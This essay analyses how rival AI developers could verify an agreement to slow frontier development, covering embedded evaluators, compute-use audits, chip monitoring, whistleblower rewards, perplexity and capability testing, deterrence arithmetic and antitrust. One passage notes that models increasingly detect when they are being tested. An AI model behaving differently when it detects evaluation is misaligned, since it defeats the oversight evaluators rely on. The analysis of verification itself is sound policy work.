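Outside evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit, could provide the best view of what happens inside a company. Nuclear power offers a good precedent. Scher notes that the US regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978. An evaluator with an employee's access could read internal messages, see which projects were running and ask engineers what those projects were for.

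The arrangements so far are much narrower. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, and Transluce, another testing group, has six weeks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators can't see the company's Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None is designed to check how fast the company is developing new models either.

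Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A rival would have good reason to want the same separation before it stopped its own work based on Accenture's findings.

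An evaluator can also miss whatever the company does not show. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they needed six days over three visits and got a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But a company cheating on a pacing agreement would have a strong reason not to fill such gaps.

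Embedded evaluators would see more trade secrets, including unreleased models and their training methods, than any other kind of inspector. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take such secrets to competitors. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second rule makes sense for protecting secrets, but it would make a pacing agreement harder to check. Someone has to apply the same standard to every company, and that is difficult after seeing only one.

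### Audits of computing use

An auditor could instead check how each developer divides its computing power among making models more capable, doing safety research and serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every company log each job run on its chips, including the user, chip type, model, data and hours. The company would publish totals, and the auditor would compare them with the log.

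Dean and Larsen think a basic version of this would be too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. They think an auditor could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures, but nobody has shown this in practice. Even a 6% error could matter. In their example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities research gets 20% of the computing. If the error is a share of the company's total computing, the true figure could be 26%, almost a third more than the company reported.

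The auditor would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. An experiment meant to make a model more honest may also make it more capable, and the company running the experiment will prefer to call it safety work. A limit on computing also wouldn't stop a company from using its computing more efficiently. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thinks such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

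Rivals could learn something about a company's priorities from published totals, but they would learn far more from the logs, which would name unreleased models and the data used to train them. An auditor could keep the logs private and publish only the totals. Scher suggests a similar approach for computer code, with an AI system that looks for forbidden research and reports only violations. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the company had shown the system all its code and had not tricked it.

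### Checks on the chips

A developer's chips could provide evidence that does not depend on the developer's own records. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to get it. Security features inside the chips could record what they run. Devices attached to the cables between chips could copy the traffic, so that an inspector could compare it with the work the developer reported. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs to show whether the reported jobs accounted for all the work the chips had done.

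In July 2025 they expected that all three methods could still be evaded until substantial further research was done. A year later Scher still thought that checks on how companies use their chips needed significant development. Some of the external devices could work with existing chips, but insecure chips might need to be replaced before anyone could trust their built-in features.

These methods are meant for jobs that use thousands of chips for several months. They would miss small experiments and any work done on chips that inspectors do not know exist. They also create a security problem, because the traffic between chips can contain the model. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to analyze that traffic on small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

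### Employees who report cheating

Whistleblower programs need no new technology. American securities regulators already pay informants 10% to 30% of the penalties they collect, and Scher reports they have paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Developers could similarly reward people who report a secret training run to an auditor they all accept.

Whistleblowing works much better when many people know about a violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 200 people know, there is about a 63% chance that at least one reports it. If only 10 know, the chance is about 5%. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a violation involving a new flagship model than one involving a small research project. They will also become less useful as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer humans will know about each violation.

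A whistleblower may reveal more than the violation, so companies will want a private channel that accepts only evidence of cheating. Employees also need to believe that it is safe to use. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders.

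### Testing the models themselves

Rivals could measure how good a model is instead of checking what goes into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

Perplexity would not work well as the only limit, because it reflects pretraining and misses the later stages that teach a model to reason or use tools. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they were almost three years apart. A cap on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into units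 differently.

Tests of what models can do would catch more of this progress, but an evaluator can test a model only if the developer hands it over. Scher also warns that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. He would treat an unexplained improvement as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of cheating.

### How much detection is enough

An agreement can work even if most cheating would go unnoticed. What matters is whether a company expects to gain by cheating:

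*chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ gain from cheating*

Suppose a developer that secretly breaks its promise gains a head start worth 10 if it isn't caught, and ends up 40 worse off than that if it is. Getting caught then leaves it 30 worse off than keeping its promise. The chance of detection has to be at least 25% to remove the incentive to cheat, because 25% of 40 is 10.

| Gain from cheating | Loss if caught | Detection needed |
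|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 25% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 40 | 75% |
| 10 | 8 | No level is enough |

In the last row, even a company that is certain to be caught comes out ahead.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar figure for a pause between two countries. Its example uses invented scores: each country gets 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully, and 1.0 if it is caught in time, because its rival starts racing again. Successful cheating therefore gains 0.7 over keeping the agreement, while getting caught scores 2.2 less than succeeding, so the chance of detection has to reach about 32% to deter cheating. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. A developer that feared losing everything to one successful cheat by a rival would want a much higher chance of detection.

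Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for the others to respond. Because both sides keep adding chips during a pause, a cheater can catch up with the leader faster the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years, so the inspectors have to work about twice as hard. After almost 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start.

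The problem is worse for rivals with similar resources. A follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This case resembles Anthropic and OpenAI's situation more closely than Gan's main example does. But a six-week or six-month slowdown would end long before 19 months, so growth in computing matters less for the delays developers have been discussing.

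The gain from cheating on an agreement depends on how long a head start lasts. If rivals can copy a new method within weeks, the gain is small. But if AI that improves itself could put one company permanently ahead, the gain might exceed any realistic penalty. The chance of detection depends on the kind of cheating, and is probably high for a new flagship model and low for a few AI agents testing algorithms.

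How much a cheater loses depends on what others can do to it. If they merely start racing again, the cheater may keep most of its lead. Customers and regulators might punish it too. Because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it could also face securities-fraud claims if it told investors it had paused when it had not. A law could impose heavier penalties. Scher guesses that criminalizing forbidden research would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

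False alarms make an agreement harder to sustain. If an honest company had a 5% chance of being wrongly accused and suffering the same loss of 40, it would lose 2 on average by joining. It would also have less reason to stay honest, so the chance of catching a real cheater would have to rise from 25% to 30% to deter cheating.

### Why rivals doubt one another

The developers have some specific reasons to distrust each other. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of use, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. The companies published their tests of each other's models later that month. So they could cooperate despite the dispute, but the tests didn't require either company to hold anything back in the belief that the other was doing the same.

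Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming that it had broken its founding commitment to work as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. In 2025 his company xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied the claims. But if Musk believes them, he has little reason to trust a promise from OpenAI to pause. He also has little reason to let inspectors into SpaceXAI if they might later work for OpenAI.

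OpenAI's evaluator program could also make its rivals cautious, because the November agreements gave much less access than Altman had promised. thezvi thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from that promise, but hopes this first phase will lead to something closer to it. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. A rival deciding whether to rely on a promise to slow down would want the terms in writing.

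### Would a neutral auditor need a waiver?

Antitrust law doesn't affect the technical difficulty of detecting cheating. Even if Congress exempted every pacing agreement, a small cluster of chips would be just as hard to find, and a network tap would still expose a company's models.

Developers can also do much of the preparatory work without an exemption. They could pay for research on chip security, agree on a format for computing logs or settle how to classify different kinds of research. A standards body could host the work on log formats and classification under the protection of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Lawyers would want to keep the logs away from competitors, because the logs show how much each company is investing in future products. A neutral auditor could receive them and publish only whether each company had stayed within its limit.

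Each developer could set its own limit on capabilities research. Suppose Anthropic announced that it would spend no more than 20% of its computing on this research, and hired an auditor to confirm it every month. OpenAI could read the audit reports and decide whether to do something similar. If neither company had promised the other anything, there would be no agreement for Section 1 to forbid, and each would still have learned what the other was doing.

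OpenAI could decide alone to publish its perplexity scores, but when it did, thezvi reports, Altman said he hoped the field could agree to "common limits". A plaintiff could call that remark an invitation to competitors, so companies would have to be careful how they described such disclosures.

Antitrust law matters more when developers want to punish a cheater. A company that exceeds a limit it set for itself may be embarrassed, but it owes its rivals nothing. To raise a cheater's loss from 8 to 40, developers might want a contract with large fines or a joint promise to cut the cheater off from shared research. Without an exemption, the fines would probably be unenforceable and the joint promise could look like a boycott. Such terms would also help an antitrust plaintiff, as Felstead has warned.

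Verification mainly determines the chance of detection, and antitrust law limits the penalties that companies can arrange among themselves. An antitrust exemption would achieve little if nobody could detect cheating, and even perfect detection would do little to deter a company that gained more from cheating than it lost. For a short delay with a small gain from cheating, public embarrassment and securities law might be penalty enough without an exemption. A six-month slowdown would be much more tempting to break, so it would probably need either legal permission for companies to penalize each other or a law that imposed penalties itself.

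Developers have not yet gone as far as the law allows. In November Lifland was still proposing audited reports on computing as a first step. Any company could commission one by itself, so antitrust law cannot explain why such reports had not become routine. It seems more likely that the idea is too new, and that companies don't want to reveal their priorities to competitors. A developer that published such reports would give its rivals a reason to trust it, and could do so without permission from them or the government.
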